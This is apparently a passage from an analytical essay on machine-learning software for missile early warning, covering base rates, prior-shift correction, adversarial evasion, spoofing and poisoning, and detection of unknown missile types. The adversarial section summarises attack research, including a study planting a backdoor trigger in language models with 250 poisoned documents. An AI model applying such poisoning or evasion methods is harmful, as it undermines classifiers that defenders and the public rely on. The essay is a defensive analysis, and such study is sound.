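A launch notice labels a launch before the sensor data arrive. The 1995 letter gave a 27-day launch window, and Norway had averaged one rocket every 20 days, so Russia could learn almost nothing from the timing. The type of rocket was the useful information, because a crew that had read the letter would have known to expect four stages.

American procedure builds expected launches into the warning categories. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction, as Hayes quotes it, sorts domestic and cooperative launches into three types:

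- Type 1 launches could become reportable events, and the sensors will probably detect them.
- Type 2 launches could not become reportable, but the sensors will probably detect them.
- Type 3 launches are research rockets, which the sensors are not expected to detect but might.

The third category shows that planners had allowed for a research rocket appearing unexpectedly on their own screens.

International notices cover only some of the launches in the background. The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union applies to long-range ballistic missiles. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, asks its members to announce missile tests and space launches, but China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. States do not usually announce wartime firings, though the first Oreshnik strike was an exception. The Kremlin said that Russia had sent the United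 States an automatic notice half an hour beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief warning.

A notice should change the estimated probability that a launch is harmless, but it should not settle the question. An attacker could announce a satellite launch and then launch a weapon, so a notice is weakest as evidence when a defender most needs it. Software that removed every announced launch from the operator's screen would hide such an attack. It is safer to compare the flight with the announcement and flag any difference in time, heading or number of stages.

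### What 1,200 to one means

At the ratio that Reim gives for SBIRS, about 1,200 false alarms to each real launch, the share of tracks that are real is

1/1,201 ≈ 0.08%

If False Track Reduction removes 80% of the false tracks and keeps every real one, 240 remain for each real launch, and the share rises to

1/241 ≈ 0.4%

The operator's workload falls by four fifths, but more than 99% of the remaining tracks are false. These are candidate tracks that software shows to operators, not alarms sent to a president, and most never become any kind of report.

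The ratio also depends on what counts as a real launch. Space Force staff said in 2023 that there were 6,500 candidate events a month, which at this ratio implies between five and six real launches. But there were 223 attempts to reach orbit that year, or about 19 a month, before counting any missiles. The ratio may leave out announced space launches, or the ratio and the event count may come from different periods or stages of processing. Anyone who uses the ratio as a prior would need to know which explanation is right, because the prior could change severalfold.

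### Correcting for new frequencies

Developers can correct the software for a prior shift without retraining it. Let p(y) be the old frequency of a class and p′(y) the new one. The corrected probability is

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y)/p(y)

The results are then scaled to add up to one. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, because dividing by the old frequency removes it from the answer and multiplying by the new frequency replaces it.

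Suppose a region normally has 27 satellite launches and three missile firings a month, and the software rates a track as 60% likely to be a satellite launch and 40% likely to be a missile. If war then raises missile firings to 270 a month, missiles go from 10% of launches to about 91%, and the corrected probability that the track is a missile is 98%.

The growth in space launches, by contrast, makes a given track less likely to be a missile. If satellite launches rise from 87 a year to 329 while missile firings stay the same, a track that once had a 50% chance of being a missile now has a 21% chance. This calculation applies only if the extra launches happen where the track began. Most of them lift off from Florida and California, so they don't change the chance that a plume over a Chinese silo field is a missile. Launch frequencies should therefore be estimated separately for each area,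 which leaves fewer launches to base each estimate on.

The formula fails when a new rocket changes p(x|y). The full expression has another factor:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y)/p(y) · p′(x|y)/p(x|y)

The simple correction assumes the last ratio is one. Suppose missiles are 10% of launches, and a burn profile appears in 10% of missile flights but 0.1% of satellite launches. A track with that profile has a 92% chance of being a missile. Now suppose satellite launches double, and a tenth of them use a new solid-fuelled rocket that shows the same profile half the time.

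| Method | Chance that the track is a missile |
|---|---|
| Old software | 92% |
| Corrected for frequency only | 85% |
| Corrected for frequency and appearance | 10% |

The new rocket has made the profile about 50 times as common among satellite launches. A correction based on launch frequency alone does not account for this change, so the software would go on reporting harmless launches as probable missiles. If a new missile instead resembled an old satellite launcher, the software would report a dangerous track as safe, even with the same correction.

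Developers can try to estimate the new frequencies from the software's output, much as they can use a known error rate to estimate the number of warheads from the number of flagged objects. Like the correction, this method requires each class to look the same as before, so a new rocket can make both wrong.

### Practice against habit

More launches give crews more practice, as Iran's two salvos of 2024 did. A satellite launch is also a good test of the sensors because the operator publishes its time, place and vehicle.

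Space launches are less useful for testing plume models than one might expect from their number, because many are flights of the same rocket. If half the variance in a model's errors is common to every flight of the same rocket, then by the usual formula for correlated samples, 165 Falcon 9 flights carry about as much information about the model's average error as two independent flights. One test of an unfamiliar missile could add more information than another hundred Falcon 9 flights.

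As space launches become more frequent, more of them happen close together by chance. If launches happened at random times, two would have occurred within half an hour of each other about once every two years in 2015. At the 2025 rate, this would happen six times a year, because the number of close pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of launches. A crew could reasonably stop treating such a pair as remarkable. Three launches within half an hour would still happen only once every 17 years, so space launches alone are no reason to dismiss a salvo of dozens.

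Regional wars change the background against which missile attacks are detected. A model trained on hundreds of salvos, all conventional and all aimed at neighbouring countries, could learn to associate many simultaneous plumes with a regional attack, and so could an operator who has watched them. There is no public evidence that either has dismissed a real threat for this reason, and a missile flying towards North America should still be distinguishable by its direction. The risk is greatest in the first minutes, before the heading is clear, and for missiles launched from a region already at war.

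A lower probability need not mean a different response. A crew should report a track if

p · M > (1 − p) · F

where p is the probability of a missile, M the harm from missing one and F the harm from a false report. If missing a missile is 100 times as harmful, the crew should report anything above about 1%, so a fall from 50% to 21% changes nothing. For warning of an attack on North America F is far larger, so the same fall could matter. In either case, software should not delete tracks simply because most launches like them have been harmless.

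## Whether an adversary could infer and exploit the training data

Most real recordings of a country's missiles come from the country's own launches. It chose the missile, the trajectory and the payload, and its engineers measured the flight more closely than any foreign satellite could. An adversary therefore knows part of the data used to train foreign warning software without stealing anything. Attackers seldom have this advantage against other kinds of software. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a study of software that spots faked images, notes that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

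An adversary that knew some of the training data would still need much more to exploit the model, and no state is publicly known to have tried to do so in missile warning. The evidence comes from game theory and from experiments on other classifiers, such as those in cars and imaging radars.

### What an adversary can and cannot learn

An adversary's most valuable knowledge is which manoeuvres and decoys it has kept out of every test. It can be fairly sure that no foreign sensor has recorded them, but it can't be sure that the software will fail against them, because developers may have simulated something similar. It also doesn't know how foreign analysts labelled the flights they did record.

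An adversary could learn some of the rest from public documents, such as the 2011 Strategic Command instruction and GAO's audits, and could use published physics to estimate roughly how bright a plume looks from orbit. Russia and China also have their own infrared warning satellites, so either country could record its own launches from space, train a classifier on the recordings and rehearse against it as a surrogate for the foreign model.

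An adversary could also learn about the training data through espionage. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, warned that rival states would try to infiltrate the development of machine-learning defences, either to reverse-engineer them or to corrupt their training data. Hoffman was writing about computer networks, but spies have also targeted missile intelligence. In the 1970s Christopher Boyce, an employee of the American contractor TRW, passed the Soviet Union secrets about satellites that intercepted missile telemetry.

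An adversary can also watch how other governments react to its launches. When the Pentagon identified North Korea's supposed satellite tests of 2022 as missile tests, North Korea learned that its cover story had failed. But such announcements come days after the launch, from analysts who have used every source available, so an adversary can learn little from them about how the software classified the flight in the first few minutes.

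The thresholds for reporting a track and the rules for combining infrared with radar remain secret. The adversary also can't submit queries to the software, which many attacks on commercial software depend on. A state that test-fires a missile normally doesn't learn whether the software reported a track. If an attacker could get yes-or-no answers like that, each one could halve the range in which a threshold might lie, so ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

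### Evasion, spoofing and poisoning

An adversary could try to make a real attack look harmless, which researchers call evasion. It would have to control what the sensors measure throughout the launch of every missile in the attack, since one correctly reported launch may be enough to raise the alarm. Changing a plume or a trajectory usually reduces range, payload or reliability. A state planning a first strike might accept that loss, but one that keeps its missiles for retaliation has much less reason to, because its enemy would already be expecting them. Disguise could also backfire in a limited strike, because if the other side discovered it, the strike might look like the start of a larger attack.

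Spoofing, or making a harmless event look like an attack, is possible without any knowledge of the classifier, because a rocket on a threatening path resembles a missile whatever it carries. (An adversary could instead interfere with the sensors or data links, but the fault would then lie outside the model.) A false alarm might tire the crews, reveal how they respond or lead commanders to distrust the software. It might also provoke a nuclear response against the state that staged it, so few governments would want the target to be fully convinced. A third party hoping to start a war between two others might, but it would have to hide where the launch came from.

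Poisoning, in which a state stages tests to corrupt models that developers train later, demands the most from the adversary. The staged flights would have to mislead analysts who also have radar data, imagery and other intelligence. The wrong labels would then have to enter the training set, and the resulting error would have to survive every model update until the attack. Each staged flight also uses up a missile and a test that the state's own engineers need. Even if the poisoning worked, the state could not be confident about its effect, because the model might dismiss the state's attack or might mistake its next satellite launch for an attack.

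### The price of a disguise

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; formally published in 2016) sets out the standard model of classifying someone who can respond to the classifier. Its opening example is school admissions. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, but if a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books.

In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f. A second player, Contestant, starts with features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant chooses

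x′ = argmax over z of [f(z) − c(x, z)]

where f is +1 for the answer Contestant wants and −1 for the other one. Turning a −1 into a +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes its features only if the cheapest successful change costs less than 2.

In missile warning, an attacker wants to be classified as harmless. The cost c covers lost range and payload, and the tests needed to make a disguise reliable. For example, Garwin estimates that a missile need be only 5% heavier to burn out in 100 seconds. If passing unnoticed is worth G rather than 2, the attacker uses a disguise when c is less than G. A second sensor reduces G, since fooling the infrared software gains little if radar will reveal the attack anyway.

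Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software relies on one feature. False tracks scatter normally around 0 and missiles around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the software reports everything above 2. Without disguise it misses 2.3% of missiles and reports 2.3% of false tracks. Now let an adversary that knows the threshold lower the feature at a fixed cost per unit, up to a total of 2:

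| Cost per unit | Largest worthwhile change | Missiles missed | False tracks reported if the threshold is lowered to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

At a cost of 2 per unit, every missile scoring between 2 and 3 can fall below the threshold. A defender who expects this can lower the threshold to 1, which brings missed missiles back to 2.3%. But the software then reports 16% of false tracks. With 6,500 candidate tracks a month, nearly all false, it would make about 1,030 false reports instead of 150.

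Moving the threshold works better for the school, because deserving applicants can also make an effort to meet a higher one. In missile warning, clouds don't respond to a new threshold, so a defender who moves it to catch an adversary that adapts gets more false alarms.

Hardt and colleagues showed that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier for a broad family of cost functions, including those in which the cost depends only on the features Contestant ends up with. For general cost functions, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when they knew the spammers' costs only roughly. This is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate what a disguise would cost a foreign missile designer.

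### Retraining against an opponent that responds

A defender can retrain the software each time the adversary changes its missiles, but the new model may prompt another change. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop, in which using a model changes the data it will meet next. Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on

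ρ = Lβ/α

Here L measures how far the data move when the model changes, while β and α describe the shape of the loss function.

In a one-feature version, ρ is simply the size of the adversary's response. If the defender lowers the threshold by one unit, the adversary lowers its missiles' feature by ρ units, the defender matches that, and so on. The threshold moves in total by

1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ)

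With ρ at 0.5, it settles 2 units below where it began, and with ρ at 0.9, 10 units below. If ρ is 1 or more, it keeps falling until the missile designers reach a physical limit.

Anagnostides and colleagues found a sharp boundary at the same point. Below 1, repeated retraining reaches a stable model, but just above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This is a worst-case result, so a particular contest between missile designers and software developers might still be easy to solve.

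*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar limit for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. No useful guarantee is possible if opponents can shift their features at least as fast as the classifier changes. The guarantee becomes possible again when features are hard enough to change, though the sets may be larger. The physical difficulty of altering a missile therefore helps the defender obtain a guarantee, as well as limiting the adversary's options.

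Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when a defender updates faster than its opponents adapt, the opponents effectively move first and have to anticipate its response. For logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, both sides preferred this order. A new missile takes years to field, so a defender that updated its software every few months would move second.

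The two sides in missile warning would probably not both prefer this, because in a nuclear attack almost anything that helps one side harms the other. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that both sides meet repeatedly and learn from their losses. That assumption reasonably describes decades of missile development, but it doesn't fit a surprise attack, which happens once.

### What experiments on other classifiers found

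Without a copy of the foreign model, an adversary would have to design a deception against a surrogate model and hope that it transferred to the real one. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested how well this works when attacker and defender differ in their data source, type of model and balance of classes. It made nearly 13,000 comparisons on three image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. Attacks generally failed to transfer when the training conditions differed, and most did much worse against a different type of model. But on the hardest task, telling men from women, the best attack succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of conditions.

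More worrying for missile warning, the same study found that when one class made up only 20% of the training data, attackers could easily disguise its members as the common class but found it extremely hard to do the reverse. False tracks outnumber missiles by about 1,200 to one in the published figure for SBIRS, so missiles could be the easier class to disguise. Developers may balance the two classes for training, which would reduce the problem.

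Physical disguises can work against infrared cameras at short range. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put insulating patches inside a coat, in a pattern calculated to hide the wearer from one detector. Volunteers wearing the coat went undetected in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors. With the same number of patches placed at random, the figures were 27% and 23%.

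The coat was less effective against six detectors that the researchers hadn't designed it for, hiding people in 19% to 50% of images. A second coat, designed against three models at once, raised that to between 57% and 68%. An adversary with several good surrogate models would therefore have a better chance of evading an unfamiliar detector than one with a single model. However, *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) argues that a practical infrared attack must work on many targets, be thermally feasible and survive changes of shape, and that existing methods don't fully achieve this.

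Attacks on radar image recognition have been shown only in simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) added four simulated reflectors to scenes containing military vehicles. An attacker who knew the recognition model could fool it in 69% of views, compared with 7% when the reflectors were arranged at random. If the attacker also knew the viewing angle, the rate rose as high as 99%. Success against other models varied widely. The paper acknowledges that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind.

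The US Air Force helped to fund that work, and Chinese military researchers study the subject too. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology attacked models that recognise radar jamming. Across nine models, again in simulation, their method beat the best earlier one by about 10% against models the attacker had no access to, though they assumed that the attacker knew the format and features of the input data. The paper doesn't cover missile warning, but it shows that military researchers have the skills to build and attack surrogates.

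Commercial products have been much harder to fool than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced the success of published methods for hiding road signs from cameras on research models, then tested them on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 tests, and their overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one attack worked every time on a commercial car, even though its original paper had reported a success rate below 20% when the attack was transferred to other models.

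Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to memory. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the detection until it has passed the sign. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once.

Warning software may behave similarly if it keeps following a track after a few clear detections. If a disguise worked on 90% of looks and the looks were independent, it would work on all 15 looks at an ordinary solid-fuelled missile about 21% of the time, and on all four looks at a fast-burning one about 66% of the time. Real looks are not independent, and if a missile's whole burn lies in a part of the range that the training data don't cover, the software may get every look wrong.

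### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted each model to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This worked in every model with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

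The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to missile tracks, since 250 flights would exceed all the ballistic missile tests in the world in 2016. But a state's own tests may be the only real examples of a missile type, so a state that wanted to poison a signature library would not need to hide a few bad examples among millions of good ones.

A state trying to poison the training data would have less control over the examples than the attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments. That attacker could write anything in the poisoned documents, including the response that the model was meant to learn. A state can only fly missiles, and foreign analysts decide how to label the flights.

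### How much carries over to missile warning

Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US military academy at West Point, argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) that opponents of military AI will have the time, energy and ability to construct deceptive inputs. Hoffman pointed out that an attacker's tool often has to work only once, while a defence has to work reliably. Hoffman's examples include an antivirus product already in use. Researchers found that it associated certain strings of characters with safe files, and that they could get malware past it by adding such a string.

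But those researchers could examine the product, and Wang and colleagues could drive the cars. Nobody could have known before the tests which of the 30 combinations would work. Hoffman also contrasted computer networks, which attackers can probe constantly, with weapons, where engagements happen only occasionally and capabilities change more slowly. A tool that needs to work only once is less attractive if it must work on the first try and failure could mean nuclear retaliation.

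Some of the methods that worked elsewhere also could not work against warning satellites. The infrared coat's performance fell quickly beyond 8 metres, where its pattern became too small in the image. From high orbit, a missile is much smaller than a single pixel, so no pattern on its surface would be visible. The software has to work from brightness over time, wavelength and motion, which depend largely on the engine and the trajectory. However, many of these satellites stay above roughly the same part of the Earth, so an adversary has a good idea of the viewing angle, which was one of the conditions in the radar simulations.

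These doubts apply much less to crude deception than to finely tuned deception, which depends on a classifier's exact boundary between two labels. Crude deception is the more realistic danger because a state that saves a new trajectory or a set of decoys for wartime needs to know only its own test record. It can benefit from the gap in the training data without having thought about machine learning.

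This affects how much developers should harden the software against tuned attacks, because hardening often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that training a detector on altered images lowered their coat's simulated success rate only from 86% to 75%. When they added more altered images to the training data, accuracy on ordinary images dropped by more than 10%. Hoffman suggests that the right balance depends on how likely an attack is. Missile warning crews see ordinary launches every week and have no known case of a tuned attack, so giving up much accuracy to guard against one would be hard to justify.

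### What secrecy protects

Secrecy does force an adversary to make larger changes to be confident that a tuned deception will work. In the one-feature example, an adversary that knew the threshold and faced a cost of 2 per unit of change could raise the share of missed missiles to 16%. Suppose it instead has only an estimate of the threshold, which happens to be correct but has a standard error of 0.5. To be 95% confident of passing, it must aim 0.82 units below the estimate. It can shift the feature by at most one unit, so only missiles that started below 2.18 can get through, and the share missed is 3.4%.

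Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks, and outsiders can often infer a classifier's rules from its results. They accepted that a good classifier might sometimes depend on secrecy. Their objection about inferring the rules is weaker in missile warning, where outsiders seldom learn the results.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding a classifier can increase the defender's mistakes. In their model, opponents don't know the current version and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, this can multiply the defender's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher the longer opponents remember old versions. If γ is 0.9, the defender makes ten times as many mistakes. But the model assumes that old versions become known, as last year's admission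 scores do, whereas a foreign government would normally have to steal old thresholds as well as the current one.

Secrecy can also hurt honest people who would gladly meet a standard if they knew it. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Ghalme and colleagues on this "price of opacity", and a finding by Cohen and colleagues that revealing part of the information can improve accuracy. Clouds can't adapt to a standard, but the scientists who launched the Norwegian rocket in 1995 would have been glad to look harmless. A launch notice lets honest launchers identify themselves without anyone having to publish the classifier.

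The greater drawback of secrecy is that it hides faults from people who might find them. Hoffman describes a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences against deceptive inputs. The developers of each defence had tested it against repeated attacks and believed it worked. Other researchers could expose the flaws only because the methods were public. The developers of secret warning software could be just as overconfident, and no outsider could correct them.

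A government can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and independent testing by keeping the thresholds secret and giving the software to cleared testers who had no part in building it. Those testers could submit as many queries as they liked, which a foreign adversary cannot. They should also try trajectories and payloads that the adversary has never tested, because the adversary knows about those gaps in the training data even if the government keeps the data secret.

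## Recognising missile types absent from the training data

Warning software will have to classify some new missiles that no sensor has recorded before, whether or not their designers meant to exploit the gap in the data. A classifier without an output for "none of the known classes" will assign such a missile to one of the known classes.

### Confidence far from the data

Most neural-network classifiers compute a raw score f_k(x) for each class k and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

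p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

The sum runs over all the known classes, so the probabilities add up to one for any input. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* explains that the highest probability is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the input belongs to any known class.

Suppose a classifier uses only burn time to tell solid-fuelled missiles from liquid-fuelled ones. In this invented example, the two types are equally common and burn for an average of 170 and 270 seconds respectively, both with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The classifier assigns a 99.6% probability of being solid-fuelled to a missile that burns for 170 seconds, and 99.999998% to one that burns for 60 seconds. Hardly any solid-fuelled missiles in the data burned for such a short time, but a liquid-fuelled missile is even less likely to do so. Because the classifier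 compares the classes only with each other, its confidence can rise as a missile moves away from both.

Open-set recognition sorts familiar inputs into the right classes and rejects unfamiliar ones, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). An outlier detector can reject unfamiliar inputs, but Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that it cannot tell the known classes apart. Missile warning needs both abilities, because most launches are of familiar types and commanders want to know which type was launched.

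### Ways to score unfamiliarity

The usual methods give each input a score and reject it if the score crosses a threshold. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), a study of drones, uses distance to the class centres. Let z be the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an input, and let μ_k and Σ_k be the mean and covariance of that list for class k. The distance is

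d_k(z) = √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the class average. The threshold for each class is the average distance of its own examples plus three standard deviations of those distances. The software picks the nearest class and accepts it only if the input's distance is within that class's threshold.

In the burn-time example, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations. The 60-second missile is 3.7 standard deviations from the solid-fuelled average, so the software rejects it. A missile that burned for 100 seconds, like the fast-burn design that Lair and colleagues considered, would be only 2.3 away, so the software would accept it as an ordinary solid-fuelled missile.

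OpenMax, the method of *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. Developers first average the network's scores over the correctly classified examples of each class and measure how far each example lies from its class average. They then fit a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest of these distances. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) lists its three parameters for each class, a shift t, a scale λ and a shape κ. For a new input at distance d, beyond t, the fitted distribution gives

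F = 1 − exp(−((d − t)/λ)^κ)

This is close to zero for an ordinary member of the class and close to one for an input further out than nearly all of them. In simplified form, OpenMax moves the share F_k of each class's score v_k to the unknown class:

new v_k = v_k(1 − F_k), v_unknown = Σ v_k F_k

Softmax then turns all the scores, including the new one, into probabilities. *MetaMax* (2022) describes how OpenMax in practice revises only the few highest scores.

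*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* found that including a larger number of extreme examples in the fit made the method better at rejecting unknown images, but beyond 20 its performance on known ones fell. Developers of missile warning software may not be able to choose the number, since some missile types have flown only a handful of times.

The energy score needs no extra fitting. It is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

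and software rejects inputs whose energy is too high. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy keeps information about the overall level of the scores that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates this with a familiar and an unfamiliar image that received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate. But ordinary training does not force the raw scores to be low where there are no data, so a new missile could still have a low energy.

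*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) mentions another family of methods, which use reconstruction error. A network learns to compress familiar inputs into a few numbers and rebuild the inputs from those numbers. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of an input x, the score is ‖x − x̂‖², and a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. In missile warning, this method could miss a new missile because many plumes brighten and fade in similar ways, so the network might rebuild the new missile's brightness curve almost as well as a familiar one's.

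Software can also test a track against a physical model of flight. It fits the model's unknown quantities θ, such as launch time and heading, and adds up the squared errors that remain:

R = Σ ((m_i − h_i(θ))/σ_i)²

Here m_i is a measurement, h_i(θ) the model's prediction and σ_i the usual measurement error. If the model is right, R should on average equal the number of measurements minus the number of fitted quantities. Suppose a satellite gets two coordinates from each look and the software fits five quantities. Fifteen looks at an ordinary solid-fuelled missile leave 25 numbers to test the model with, but four looks at a fast-burning one leave only three. Radar also gets few measurements in the boost phase, typically 10 to 20 in total according to *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*.

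The physical test is much stronger after burnout. Objects that a missile releases in midcourse follow a ballistic path, as *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* notes. A glider whose lift accelerates it at 4 metres per second squared departs from that path by 200 metres in ten seconds and 1.8 kilometres in 30. Software can detect this departure without any gliders in its training data. A weapon in low orbit also moves without thrust or lift, so the test would not flag it until it braked.

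### Experiments with withheld classes

Researchers test these methods by withholding some classes from training. The public experiments use vehicles, aircraft and drones, so applying their results to missiles is an inference. Safaei and colleagues trained on five vehicle types at a time, chosen at random from eight, and tested on all eight in visible and thermal images. They called their work the first on open-set target recognition, but *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) lists radar papers on the subject from 2016 and 2017.

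*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses infrared images from the same collection and adds a second network that scores whether an object belongs to the class assigned by the first. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenMax to simulated radar profiles of aircraft under jamming. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) simulates the radar signatures of drones and birds, and trains a classifier with artificial examples that obey the physics of rotors.

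The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that the method gives a random known object a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Experiment | Known classes | Withheld classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaei and colleagues, thermal, 1,000 metres | 5 vehicles | 3 vehicles | 96% |
| Safaei and colleagues, thermal, 3,000 metres | 5 vehicles | 3 vehicles | 88% |
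| Cuellar and colleagues, mixed vehicles | 7 | 4 | 90% |
| Cuellar and colleagues, wheeled known | 6 wheeled | 5 tracked | 87% |
| Cuellar and colleagues, tracked known | 5 tracked | 6 wheeled | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 91% |
| Kulhandjian and Aslanyan | 3 to 5 drones and birds | 1 to 3 drones | 25–56% |

An AUROC does not give the detection rate at any particular threshold. Zhao and colleagues set their threshold so that the software accepted 99.75% of known aircraft and wrongly flagged 0.25%, but they did not report how many unknown aircraft it caught. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 91% means the software would catch only about 17% of unknown aircraft at that threshold. If it were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of known aircraft, it would catch about 58% of unknown ones.

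Specialised methods sometimes improve little on simple ones. On Safaei and colleagues' thermal images, a simple threshold on softmax confidence came within two points of their own method at both distances. At 3,000 metres, their results varied by far more than two points depending on which vehicles were withheld. A more accurate classifier can also be worse at rejecting unknown types. When Cuellar and colleagues switched to a different network on the mixed vehicles, accuracy on known types rose from 82.9% to 83.8%, but the AUROC fell from 90% to 82%.

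The result for tracked vehicles is surprising, since a person would easily notice that a vehicle has wheels. But a network trained only on tracked vehicles has no examples that would teach it to look for wheels. Software trained only to tell ballistic missiles apart could likewise ignore the feature that makes a new missile different.

An unknown class is harder to reject when it resembles a known one, and many new missiles are modified versions of old ones. The clearest recent evidence of this difficulty comes from software that identifies which AI system made an image. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained such software on 17 image generators and withheld 10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known generators. Modified versions of a known generator were the hardest to reject, and the software assigned images from three withheld generators to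 known ones with high confidence. In *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a study of nearly identical statues, a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues also accepted 22% to 67% of unknown ones, depending on the network.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan's method classified known drone types with 91% to 97% accuracy, but its ability to notice unknown types ranged from slightly better than guessing to far worse. When they withheld only a racing drone from training, the method rated it as more familiar than a known type about three quarters of the time. The method separated two unknown drone types from each other almost perfectly, which they present as the more important result. For missile warning, noticing unknown types matters more, because software has to notice that a missile is new before sorting it into a group.

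### False flags from old types in new conditions

A detector can flag a familiar type as unknown if the training data only include it under other conditions. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle, with noise added. They set a detector to flag 1% of such simulated images, based on the distance to the nearest training example. It flagged 16% to 32% of real images of the same vehicles from similar angles, depending on the network, and 82% to 96% of those from a much steeper angle.

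A flag was a poor indicator that an image had been misclassified. At the steep angle, one network had 109 of its 114 images flagged but classified 80% of those correctly, while another classified only 25% of its flagged images correctly. Signature libraries also depend heavily on simulation, so a detector calibrated on simulated plumes could flag many ordinary launches.

The opposite error occurs when a classifier treats the conditions as a clue to the type. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Thirty types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten only at 15. When tested at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 9% of the images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the other thirty. Accuracy was 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees,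 so adding them for most types made recognition of the rest worse.

If a missile has flown only lofted tests, and the library contains other countries' missiles on ordinary trajectories, the software might learn that an ordinary trajectory means one of those other missiles. It could then misidentify the first missile when it is fired on an ordinary trajectory.

### No guarantee without an assumption

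*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unknown classes in every case. Overlap is one obstacle, because no rule can separate a new missile from an old one when both produce the same measurements. The paper also proves that, for many kinds of classifier, detection can be impossible to learn even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to all kinds of classifier, and to methods with no limit on the number of examples they may use.

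Suppose a known missile has burned for 165, 170 and 180 seconds in its tests, and a new launch burns for 175. The known missile may sometimes burn for 175 seconds, or it may never do so and the launch may be of a new type. The test data fit both possibilities equally well because they contain no examples of the new type. More tests would narrow the gaps between recorded values but never close them all.

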